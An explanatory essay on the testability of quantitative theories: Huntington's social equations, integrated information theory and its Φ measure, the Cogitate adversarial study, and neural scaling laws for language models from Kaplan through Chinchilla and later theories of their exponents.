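The idea is that people who move to cities, learn to read and follow the news come to expect more from life. If the economy does not keep up, they become frustrated. If they also have few chances to move up in society, they turn to politics, and weak institutions cannot cope with them.

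The mathematician Neal Koblitz attacked the equations in *Mathematics as Propaganda* (1981). He doubted that anyone could express any of the seven terms as a single number, and asked what their units were. He also asked whether readers could apply school algebra to the equations. If so, social mobilisation equals economic development times mobility opportunities times political institutionalisation times political instability, which Koblitz considered absurd. The algebraic objection is weak on its own, since physicists also rearrange formulas. But physicists can measure each term separately and check the result. Koblitz adds that when a friend criticised the equations in a seminar on historical method, the professors and other students objected, and some of them had trouble following the algebra.

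The dispute became public when members nominated Huntington for the US National Academy of Sciences. The academy did not elect him in 1986 and turned him down again in 1987, after a campaign led by the Yale mathematician Serge Lang. Lang asked how anyone had measured things like social frustration. In The Harvard Crimson's *On a Recent Non-Election to the NAS*, he wrote that Huntington gave only an illusion of "setting a scientific stage" for what were really political opinions. He also attacked Huntington's writings on the Vietnam War and his failure to release a report he had written for the State Department.

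Herbert Simon, a member of the academy and a Nobel laureate in economics, defended Huntington in a paper called "Some Trivial But Useful Mathematics". An abstract quoted by EconoSpeak (2008) describes a heated exchange that followed between Simon and three mathematicians, including Koblitz. In *Unclad emperors*, Simon (1988) argued that much reasoning about magnitudes, in both natural and social science, uses only their order. Economists, for example, draw sound conclusions from a downward-sloping demand curve without knowing its formula. On this reading, Huntington's first equation means that frustration rises with mobilisation and falls with development, a claim that needs no units and could be false.

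Simon's general point is correct, but it supports less of Huntington's argument than it seems to. In a modernising country, mobilisation and development usually both rise, and knowing only the order of their levels doesn't determine whether the ratio between them rises or falls. Suppose a researcher scores mobilisation as rising from 2 to 4 while development rises from 1 to 3. Frustration, the ratio of mobilisation to development, falls from 2 to about 1.3. If another researcher ranks the same conditions in the same order but scores the higher level of mobilisation as 8, frustration rises from 2 to about 2.7. Huntington's thesis was that mobilisation tends to outpace development, and testing it requires a scale that captures more than order.

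Even a claim that only ranks countries by frustration needs some procedure for deciding which of two countries is more frustrated. Lang and Koblitz had asked for such a procedure, and Simon's argument about order does not provide one.

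## Whether integrated information theory yields predictions that can fail

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, includes a detailed procedure for calculating how much consciousness a physical system has, whereas Huntington never explained how to calculate social frustration. The procedure produces a number called Φ (phi), which a computer can calculate for a circuit of a few switches. Nobody has calculated it for a brain, and researchers disagree about whether any experiment could show that the theory is wrong.

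### From experience to Φ

Tononi starts from experience and asks what a physical system must be like to have it, whereas most theories of consciousness start from the brain and try to explain how it produces experience. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version of his theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They hold that every conceivable experience exists and has five further properties. It exists for whoever has it (intrinsicality), it is one specific experience (information), it is a single whole (integration), it has definite borders (exclusion), and it has parts that relate to each other (composition). They call these axioms because they think nobody can coherently deny them. For example, someone who tries to imagine an experience that isn't a whole ends up imagining two experiences, each of which is a whole.

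Each axiom has a matching postulate about physical systems. For instance, one axiom is that experience is a whole, and its postulate is that cutting the system behind the experience in two must destroy some of the system's influence on itself. Albantakis and colleagues call the step from axiom to postulate an "inference to a good explanation". It is not a deduction, so a critic could accept the axiom and still doubt the postulate.

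The postulate of integration leads to a formula. Let p be the probability that the system's current state produces a particular next state, and let p_cut be the same probability after random noise has replaced the signals between two parts of the system. The cut then costs

φ = p·log₂(p/p_cut)

A similar calculation runs backwards, from the current state to its cause, and the smaller result counts.

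Suppose two switches, A and B, copy each other at every step. If A is on and B is off, then A will be off and B on at the next step with probability p = 1. If coin tosses replace the signals in both directions, the probability of that outcome falls to 1/4, a loss of log₂4 = 2. Replacing the signal in only one direction gives a loss of 1. The loss per connection is the same in both cases, and the larger total counts in a tie, so φ = 2.

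If we remove the connection from B to A, B still copies A but cannot affect it. Blocking signals from B to A then changes nothing, so p_cut equals p and the logarithm is zero. The procedure always picks the cut that does the least damage relative to the number of connections it could block, so φ is zero for this circuit. Any feedforward circuit, one in which signals never return to where they started, also has a φ of zero.

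A system with a positive φ is conscious only if no overlapping system has a higher one. In one example, a pair of units has a φ of 0.17 and a trio that includes the pair has 0.13, so the pair is conscious and the trio is not. Capital Φ measures how much consciousness such a system has. It is the sum of the φ values for all the groups of units that have an irreducible cause and effect within the system, and for the overlaps between these causes and effects. Φ depends heavily on the wiring. It is 7.65 for six units in a ring, each copying the one before, and 6,747 for six units in a lattice with many cross-connections.

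### Why nobody has a value for the brain

The number of groups to check doubles with every added unit, so the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, point out a more basic problem. The formulas need the probability of each next state given only the present one. They also have to be applied at every possible level of detail, from brain regions down to particles, to find the level with the highest φ. At many of these levels, the present state is not enough to determine these probabilities. For example, a neuron that fired a few milliseconds ago is harder to set off than one that has been silent for a while, but a list of the neurons firing now does not distinguish the two. The formulas then have no definite result, so Φ is undefined for a brain.

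Researchers have used substitutes for integrated information, the most successful of which is the perturbational complexity index (PCI). An experimenter stimulates the brain with a magnetic pulse and measures how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, the response stays local and looks much the same at every electrode, while in people who are awake it spreads and varies. Doctors have also used PCI to assess patients with brain injuries.

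Barrett and colleagues argue that PCI is a proxy for Φ, not an approximation. Newton's theory of gravity counts as an approximation of Einstein's because physicists can calculate how much the two theories differ in predicting a rocket's path. Nobody can calculate how far PCI is from a brain's Φ, because the brain has no defined Φ. When researchers tried several proxies on simple simulated systems, the same change often raised some and lowered others.

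The PCI results support what Barrett and colleagues call weak IIT, the idea that consciousness goes with brain activity that is both varied and integrated, but other theories can explain the results too. They add little support for strong IIT, which holds that an experience is identical to the structure that Φ summarizes. Still, Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone would have invented PCI without some version of the theory. If they are right, IIT deserves credit for leading researchers to a useful idea.

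### The conscious grid

Because Φ has an exact definition, critics can work out what it implies for systems other than brains. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used an earlier definition in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014) to describe a simple system with a very large Φ. The system takes a list of n numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and outputs the polynomial's values at n points. Every output depends on every input, so any way of dividing the list in two cuts off a lot of information.

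The definition gave no single answer for this system, because every division tied. Aaronson avoided this by computing only half of the outputs and repeating each one. Φ then equals half of all the information in the system. He estimated that with 10¹⁴ numbers, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. CD and DVD players do similar arithmetic to correct errors, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious. Aaronson also noted that he had obtained a large, well-defined Φ by making the system less integrated, which suggested to him that the definition was fragile.

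In his reply to Aaronson, which Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me* introduces, Tononi accepted that even a simple grid of logic gates would be highly conscious if it were large enough. His supporters have since argued that a grid might experience empty space because its neighbouring groups of units overlap in the same pattern as the regions of a person's visual field.

Barrett and colleagues try to make it easier to accept that a grid of inactive gates could be conscious. Its experience would never change, because the grid never changes state, and would contain only empty space. They suggest describing consciousness by several quantities, such as average Φ, how much the experience varies and how complex its structure is. The grid would score highly only on average Φ. But this reply revises the theory more than it defends it, because Albantakis and colleagues identify Φ with the quantity of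 consciousness.

Aaronson thinks agreement with common sense is basically the only test available, because nobody can observe consciousness in a grid. Common sense is a poor guide to unfamiliar things. Physicists accepted black holes, a stranger conclusion than conscious grids, because they had already tested the same equations on planets and starlight. Nobody has compared a person's Φ with that person's experience, so IIT has no such record to extrapolate from.

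### The unfolding argument

Albantakis and colleagues describe three circuits that could each run a tollbooth. Each has three switches and opens the gate after counting eight coins, and all three go through matching sequences of eight internal states. Their wiring differs, so Φ is 21.01 for one circuit and 3.64 for another. In the third, the connections run only from one switch to the other two, so φ is zero and the circuit is not conscious as a whole. By the same reasoning, a digital computer could in principle do everything a conscious person does while experiencing nothing, or nothing like what people experience.

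In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) use this result to argue against the theory. They rely on the mathematical fact, which IIT's supporters accept, that a feedforward network can imitate any feedback network. Suppose a circuit receives a pulse or no pulse at each of three steps and has to report whether the number of pulses was odd. A feedback circuit can do this with one unit that changes state at every pulse. A feedforward circuit can use one unit to compare the first two inputs and another to compare that result with the third. Both circuits give the same answer for all eight possible sequences. Longer sequences require more feedforward units but no loop.

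The argument is that scientists learn what people are conscious of from their reports, or from measurements checked against reports. Every feedback system has a feedforward counterpart that gives the same reports in the same circumstances, so researchers cannot tell the two apart by experiment without looking inside. They also cannot use the inner workings to decide which one is conscious, because they are still trying to discover how inner workings relate to consciousness.

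If reports are good evidence of consciousness, a feedforward copy of someone who reports seeing a face also sees a face, and IIT is false. If supporters of IIT insist that the copy is unconscious, their only reason is the theory itself. Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT is either false or outside science. They apply the same argument to recurrent processing theory, which holds that feedback between brain areas makes perception conscious.

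Some critics reject the premise about inner workings. They think researchers can use measurements of brain activity as evidence of consciousness, much as instrument makers came to trust thermometers at temperatures nobody could check by touch. This is reasonable once a measure agrees with what people report about their experiences. But those people all have brains full of feedback loops, so this agreement would not show whether consciousness depends on the loops or on what the brain does with them.

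Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) also argue, in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, that the theory undermines its own axioms. A feedforward copy of a person would produce the same reports of unified, structured experience as the person does, and according to IIT those reports would be false. If consciousness makes no difference to what a system reports about it, people's reports of their own experience are also untrustworthy, yet the axioms come from such reports. A supporter can answer that each person knows the axioms directly, without relying on reports, but that kind of knowledge is hard to use in an experiment.

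### Swapping the system and keeping the report

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, extended the problem to other theories. A test of a theory of consciousness compares a prediction with an inference. The prediction is what the theory implies about someone's experience, given data about their brain. The inference is what the experimenters conclude about that experience, usually from the person's report. If the two disagree, the theory has failed.

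Suppose another system could replace the brain and still produce the same report. The inference from the report stays the same. If the theory's prediction changes, it disagrees with the inference for at least one of the systems, and the theory is false. Kleiner and Hoel argue that such replacements always exist when predictions and reports can vary independently. A theory avoids this result if its prediction can change only when the report does, but then the prediction and the inference can never disagree, and no test can count against the theory.

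The argument assumes that a report is equally good evidence whichever system produces it, but someone might trust a person's report and ignore the same words from a machine. In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) do not forbid this, but they point out that people can agree on whether a theory has failed only if they settle the rule of inference beforehand. Otherwise a theorist can choose a rule after seeing the data, as Bayesian modellers can choose a prior.

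Functionalists believe that experience depends on what a system's states do, whatever the system is made of. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) argues that their theories can avoid the damaging replacements. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, answers that a theory based only on inputs and outputs is trivial, because its predictions can never conflict with behaviour. He thinks a theory might avoid both problems if it linked consciousness to continual learning. A brain changes with everything it does, which makes it harder to replace with a fixed device that gives the same responses. A language model whose weights stay the same during use is much easier to replace, and Hoel concludes that such models are not conscious. That conclusion holds only if his conditions for a scientific theory of consciousness also determine which systems are conscious, but a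 system might be conscious even if no testable theory could establish it.

### The Cogitate study

While this debate went on, supporters of IIT and of a rival, global neuronal workspace theory, agreed on experiments that could count against either. According to the workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. IIT's supporters expect the seat of consciousness to be mainly at the back. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan, and researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

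*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports the results of the study, known as Cogitate, which had 256 participants. The team scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow, and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone saw pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, turned left, right or forward and shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Their task was to spot a few particular targets, so most of the pictures required no response.

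The two sides had registered predictions about three things: where in the brain a computer could read off what a person was seeing, which areas fall into synchrony, and how activity changes while a picture stays in view. IIT's supporters expected activity at the back of the brain to last as long as the picture. Supporters of the workspace theory expected a burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared.

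| Prediction | IIT | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Held: at the back, and adding prefrontal data did not help | Held for the kind of picture, mostly failed for its orientation |
| How activity changes | Met the agreed criteria, but information about orientation faded after 0.5 seconds | Failed: no prefrontal burst when the picture disappeared |
| Which areas synchronise | Failed: no lasting synchrony at the back | Failed on the registered measure, held on an exploratory one |

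None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed a pair of bursts at the times the workspace theory requires. Weak equipment probably doesn't explain this, since many of the same electrodes responded strongly when pictures appeared. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture was visible. Synchrony there lasted less than 0.75 seconds and occurred at lower frequencies than IIT's supporters had predicted.

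### Whether the study tested Φ

IIT's predictions depended on a chain of auxiliary assumptions. In small simulated networks, lattices have a high Φ. The back of the cortex seems to have lattice-like wiring, so it probably has a high Φ too. If it does, the neurons that contribute to seeing a face should influence each other for as long as the person sees it. That influence should show up as synchrony fast enough to count as gamma waves. No step uses a value of Φ for any brain. The published plan calls the location at the back of the cortex "an auxiliary prediction of IIT".

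Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, and that supporters could respond to a failure by changing the theory's anatomical claims and keeping the core. IIT's supporters have started to do so. They suggest that the synchrony may occur at lower frequencies, and that the study could have missed it because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Both suggestions are plausible and testable. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan experiments on monkeys and mice.

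The successful predictions provide as little evidence about Φ as the failed one does. Recurrent processing theory also implies that the back of the brain holds the content of visual experience, and some related theories imply that activity there lasts as long as the experience. The failed prediction, about synchrony, was more distinctive of IIT. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) concludes more broadly that the main weakness lies in the measurements, since several theories make the same predictions about brain regions.

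Even so, the study tested both theories much better than earlier studies had. Both sides had committed in advance to what would count as failure, and each theory failed some of its tests. The results weaken IIT's account of where and how the brain produces visual experience, but leave its formula about as well supported as before.

### The charge of pseudoscience

In September 2023, after the first Cogitate results had brought IIT a lot of publicity, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. They objected that experiments had tested only auxiliary ideas, many of which other theories share. They also worried that people might rely on the theory in decisions about coma patients or abortion. In 2025 a group that included many of the signatories, writing as IIT-Concerned, argued at greater length in Nature Neuroscience that the theory's core claims are untestable even in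 principle.

Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal that the dispute was between two paradigms, one that starts from experience and one that starts from what a system does. Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth argued for moving beyond the accusations on both sides. Barrett and colleagues, who include Seth, respond to the common complaint that IIT implies a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is almost everywhere. They accept that the theory implies every bit of matter belongs to some conscious system, but say that nearly all of these systems have next to no experience. They also argue that every theory of consciousness has implausible consequences, including the standard view that unconscious matter somehow produces experience.

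The critics are right about the evidence for strong IIT. Cogitate could not have refuted the claim that experience is identical to the structure behind Φ, and no experiment can refute it for brains until someone defines Φ in a way that works for them. Barrett and colleagues do not know whether this can be done, and they add that anyone who did it would then have to show that no other formula fits the axioms equally well. To show that strong IIT is untestable even in principle, critics would also need something like the unfolding argument, which threatens other theories as well.

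IIT's supporters agreed in advance on what would count against the theory and coauthored the paper that reported the failure, whereas the word "pseudoscience" usually suggests that a theory's supporters avoid tests. Hoel objects to singling out IIT because no current theory of consciousness does better. The workspace theory also failed part of the Cogitate test, and if its supporters define consciousness as information available for report, no report could contradict it. That is a reason to treat the theories alike, but it doesn't make any of them well tested.

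### Inactive neurons

One prediction depends much more directly on Φ. The formula covers what units could do as well as what they are doing, so an inactive neuron can contribute to experience but a disabled one cannot. Albantakis and colleagues give the example of a five-unit network in which Φ is 10.79 when a certain unit is on, slightly higher when it is off, and 3.31 when it is off and cannot switch on. As *Does integrated information theory make testable predictions* (Bartlett, 2022) discusses, disabling neurons that were already silent could therefore change what a person experiences at that moment. On theories that link experience only to brain activity, it should make no difference.

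INTREPID, another collaboration between rival theorists, plans to test key predictions of this kind. According to the University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID* page, Tononi leads for IIT, and its rivals are Karl Friston's active inference and neurorepresentationalism, for which Cyriel Pennartz leads. Both rival theories treat perception as a model the brain builds of its surroundings. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness (INTREPID)* (2025) lists methods including optogenetics, which lets researchers switch selected neurons on or off with light. The theorists compare their views in *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*, a joint review by Corcoran, Haun and colleagues (2025), but the collaboration does not appear to have published results from its main experiments.

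Even this test has to overcome the problem of relying on reports. A silent neuron sends no signals, so disabling it should at first change nothing in the rest of the brain, including the parts that produce speech and movement. A person would therefore give the same report as before, even if their experience had changed. If the report or an animal's behaviour did change, other neurons must have changed their activity, and supporters of a rival theory could attribute the change in experience to that activity.

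## Whether neural scaling laws are laws or fitted curves

A language model's test loss is much easier to measure than Φ. The model reads text from outside its training data and, at each point, gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The loss, like Centaur's score, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a loss of 2.3 is equivalent to giving the right token a 10 per cent chance every time. Loss falls smoothly as engineers increase a model's size, training data or computing power. Scaling laws are formulas for this fall, and companies use them to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. Whether the formulas count as laws depends on how well they predict the loss of models that nobody has trained yet, and on whether any theory explains their exponents.

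### Three power laws from 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. They varied the training data from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. If only a model's size holds it back, they found, its loss is

L = (N_c/N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant of about 88 trillion. If only the number of training tokens, D, holds it back, the loss is

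L = (D_c/D)^0.095

where D_c is about 54 trillion. A similar formula, with an exponent of 0.050, gives the loss for a computing budget that engineers spend in the best possible way.

The exponents determine how quickly returns diminish. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, and doubling the data multiplies it by 0.94. N_c is the size at which the loss would reach 1. Its value depends on how researchers divide text into tokens, so Kaplan and colleagues did not treat it as fundamental.

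Loss followed the same trend with network size over six orders of magnitude, and a network's shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that only translate between tokens and numbers, because counting them made the trend less clear. They based their formula combining size and data on three principles, one of which they called speculative, and wrote that the formula's most important justification was its close fit. They said they had no solid theory for any of their laws.

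### A floor that small models do not reveal

In all these formulas, the loss approaches zero as the model, data and budget grow. Real text is never perfectly predictable, so the loss must level off above zero, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged. Adding a constant, the floor, allows for this. The table compares their formula for model size with 1 + 14.3/N^0.112, which has a floor of 1 and constants chosen to match theirs on small models.

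 Here I is the loss with a floor of 1.

| Parameters | Pure power law | With a floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 | 4.04 |
| 10 million | 3.37 | 3.35 |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 2.82 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 1.84 |
| 1 trillion | 1.41 | 1.65 |

Up to a billion parameters, the two formulas never differ by more than 0.03. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their losses varied by about 0.02 from one random starting point to another, so experiments on models of this size would hardly distinguish the formulas. At a trillion parameters, the gap is 0.24. Reaching a loss of 1.67 would take 100 billion parameters under the pure power law and about 700 billion under the other formula.

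Kaplan and colleagues also found that their formulas would eventually contradict each other. With enough computing power, the predicted loss fell below the lowest value their data formula allowed. They put the crossing point at roughly a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and a loss of 1.7. They expected their laws to break down there or earlier, but thought this point was many orders of magnitude away. The computing power at that point was about one and a half times what DeepMind used for its model Gopher, announced in 2021.

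### How to spend a computing budget

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND operations. For a fixed computing budget, a larger model therefore has to train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues advised engineers to use most of any increase in computing power to enlarge the model. With ten times as much, they recommended making the model more than five times larger but not quite doubling the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this advice seems to contradict the exponents, since loss falls faster with data than with size. The advice came from a separate formula for how loss falls during training, in which extra steps soon stop helping much.

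Companies built models accordingly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For Gopher, these give an extra loss of 0.05 from finite parameters and 0.25 from finite data, so Gopher was limited much more by data than by parameters.

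The best split of a budget follows from calculus. Replacing D with C/(6N) and setting the slope to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If the two exponents are equal, the ratio of data to model size, D/N, is the same for every budget, so engineers should increase size and data in proportion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes the finding that the exponents are nearly equal as the main empirical basis for this rule.

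Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same computing power as Gopher. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher. Chinchilla was over four times larger than any model they had used for fitting, so this was an out-of-sample test. It was a stricter test of the advice than of the formula, because many other formulas would also have favoured more data.

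### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which engineers usually lower gradually during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length. Partway through a run, while the rate is still high, the loss is worse than it would be if the schedule had been set to end there. This made short runs look less effective than they were, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with the compute budget than it does.

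This explanation was reasonable, but other causes turned out to matter more. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed its causes one at a time. Kaplan's team had left out the computation used by the network's last layer and had not tuned the training settings separately for each model size. They had also raised the learning rate too slowly at the start. This warm-up took about 1.6 billion tokens, which is more than a model with under 80 million parameters should see in its whole training at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. After correcting these three problems, Porian and colleagues obtained Hoffmann's rule, even without carefully lowering the learning rate.

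The 2020 advice therefore failed because of auxiliary assumptions about how to train and count, and the close fit of the curves did not reveal the problem.

Hoffmann's team estimated the best model size in three ways, and the fitted formula disagreed with the other two. For Gopher's compute budget, it gave 40 billion parameters, or about 60 tokens per parameter, but the team chose 70 billion for Chinchilla. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that one of the team's other methods, applied to a different collection of text, gave 73 billion.

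In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed much of the data from a published graph and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's constants did not fit these data well, and the stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. This happened because the fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made them so small that the program stopped before reaching the best values.

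The new fit raised the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.37 and the floor, E, from 1.69 to 1.82. With the new constants, the formula gives an optimal size of about 72 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, close to Chinchilla's actual size. The correction left the practical advice unchanged and removed an inconsistency. But it also moved E by 0.13 without any new experiments. That shift is more than twice the difference in loss that the original formula implied between Gopher and Chinchilla, so it would be a mistake to treat E as a measurement of how unpredictable language is.

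### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a bolder extrapolation. Engineers fitted a power law with a floor, L = aC^b + c, to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, they very accurately predicted its final loss on some of the company's own code, which was not in the training data.

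This prediction is much better evidence than a good fit, because all three free parameters were fixed in advance. In the table above, two formulas that agreed on small models also gave clearly different predictions after a hundredfold increase in size. But OpenAI published the prediction only together with the result and did not disclose GPT-4's size or computing power, so outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI also fitted the curve to its own training method, so the success does not confirm Kaplan's or Hoffmann's constants.

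Hoffmann's formula has done less well in a similar test. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), it describes the team's full data set well, but when researchers fit it only to the smaller runs, its predictions for larger runs get worse as the gap in computing power widens.

### An exponent from the statistics of text

Even if scaling laws extrapolated perfectly, that would not explain why their exponents have the values they do. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive the exponent for data from two properties of the text itself.

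The first step concerns how far back a model can usefully look. Tokens that are close together are strongly correlated, and the correlation weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). (This β is unrelated to Hoffmann's.) A model has to learn the correlations from a finite sample of P tokens, where random noise has a size of about 1/√P. It can detect a correlation only if the correlation is stronger than the noise, so the greatest usable distance is

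n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

Looking further back makes the next token easier to predict. Let H_n be the uncertainty that remains when an ideal predictor knows the previous n tokens, and H_∞ the uncertainty that remains however many it knows. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the difference shrinks as n^(−γ). Putting n* in place of n gives the loss above the floor:

L − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325. Ten times as much training text should then let a model use text from 3.7 times further back, which cuts the loss above the floor by about 35 per cent. The other data set, WikiText, consists of Wikipedia articles. The table compares the predictions with exponents fitted to the losses of GPT-2-style networks, starting from the smallest amounts of data. The predicted ranges cover one standard error, and the measured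 ones are 95 per cent intervals.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 (0.172 to 0.198) | 0.141 (0.116 to 0.166) |
| Measured, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

The prediction has no free parameters, in the sense that nobody adjusted γ or β to match the measured exponents. It could easily have failed, since a prediction of 0.095 (Kaplan's exponent) or 0.28 (Hoffmann's) would have been outside the measured ranges. In a second test, Cagnetta and colleagues plotted separate loss curves for predictions from different numbers of previous tokens. When they rescaled the curves using γ and β, the curves fell almost on top of each other, as the theory predicted.

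The inputs are less independent of trained networks than "statistics of text" suggests. Nobody can count every long sequence of tokens, so the team estimated γ from the losses of trained networks. Networks of other designs and a method based on counting gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. But the central estimate for WikiText rests on only three points. There was also an exception for a LLaMA-style network trained on TinyStories, where the curves lined up best with a β of about 0.65. That would imply an exponent of 0.25, though the network's overall loss was still compatible with an exponent of 0.185.

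The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of all the text within its reach, so that reach is the main limit. The team found support for this in its own networks but expects it to fail for shallow ones. The experiments were also small. Most of the networks had about 100 million parameters and a useful reach of a few tens of tokens, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and can take in over 100,000 at once. Simon and colleagues had called the prediction of such exponents a decisive test for a theory of scaling, and Cagnetta's theory has passed it only for text a few sentences long.

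### Other routes to a power law

Many mechanisms produce power laws, so the shape of the curve supports none of them in particular. A popular explanation is that a network learns skills in order from most to least common. If the k-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.1, then after the network has learned the first n, the rest have a combined frequency roughly proportional to 1/n^0.1. The loss then follows a power law because the skill frequencies do. But researchers have also found power laws in networks trained on random walks, where the data have no such structure.

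Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents hardly depend on the text. Language models use a function called softmax to turn raw scores into probabilities. When the right answers are nearly certain, softmax slows learning so that the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time, which Liu and Gore treat as roughly proportional to the amount of data. They also argue that one part of the remaining loss is inversely proportional to a network's width and another to its depth. The number of parameters, N, grows as the depth times the square of the width. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3), so the exponents for size and data are both 1/3.

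The corrected fit of Hoffmann's data, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, agrees well with the theoretical values. Liu and Gore also cite the original 0.28 as support, but that number came from a fitting program that stopped too early. In most of their own comparisons, they fixed the exponents at the theoretical values and fitted only the other constants. When they let the exponent for training time vary in four models, it was between 0.31 and 0.37.

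Changing the text should change the exponent on Cagnetta's theory, but only the constants in front on Liu and Gore's. The exponents Cagnetta measured for stories and Wikipedia differ, which counts against a fixed exponent at that scale. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories are right, and that the text matters early in training and softmax dominates later. This is plausible, but they have not yet worked out where the first regime ends. Until someone does, defenders of either theory can explain away an exponent that doesn't fit by assigning it to the other regime.

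Part of the disagreement may also come from how the floor is handled. Liu and Gore subtract a fitted floor before comparing exponents, but Cagnetta and colleagues appear to fit their curves without one. In the earlier example, exponents of 0.076 and 0.112 described the same small models almost equally well and differed only because of the floor.

### From loss to what a model can do

Performance on the tasks most people care about, such as writing a program or answering a medical question, scales much less regularly than loss. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On some tasks, such as arithmetic, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply.

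Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy per digit rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 per cent. The score seems to jump, although accuracy per digit improved steadily. Schaeffer's team made jumps in arithmetic disappear by giving partial credit, and created jumps in image tasks by choosing a stricter scoring rule.

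This removes much of the mystery, but the practical problem of prediction remains. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with a wrong digit, so the score that requires every digit to be correct may be the relevant one. To predict that score, researchers need to know how accuracy per digit depends on loss, and that relationship varies from task to task. Some predictions have worked. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest ones. On another task, larger models had been doing steadily worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

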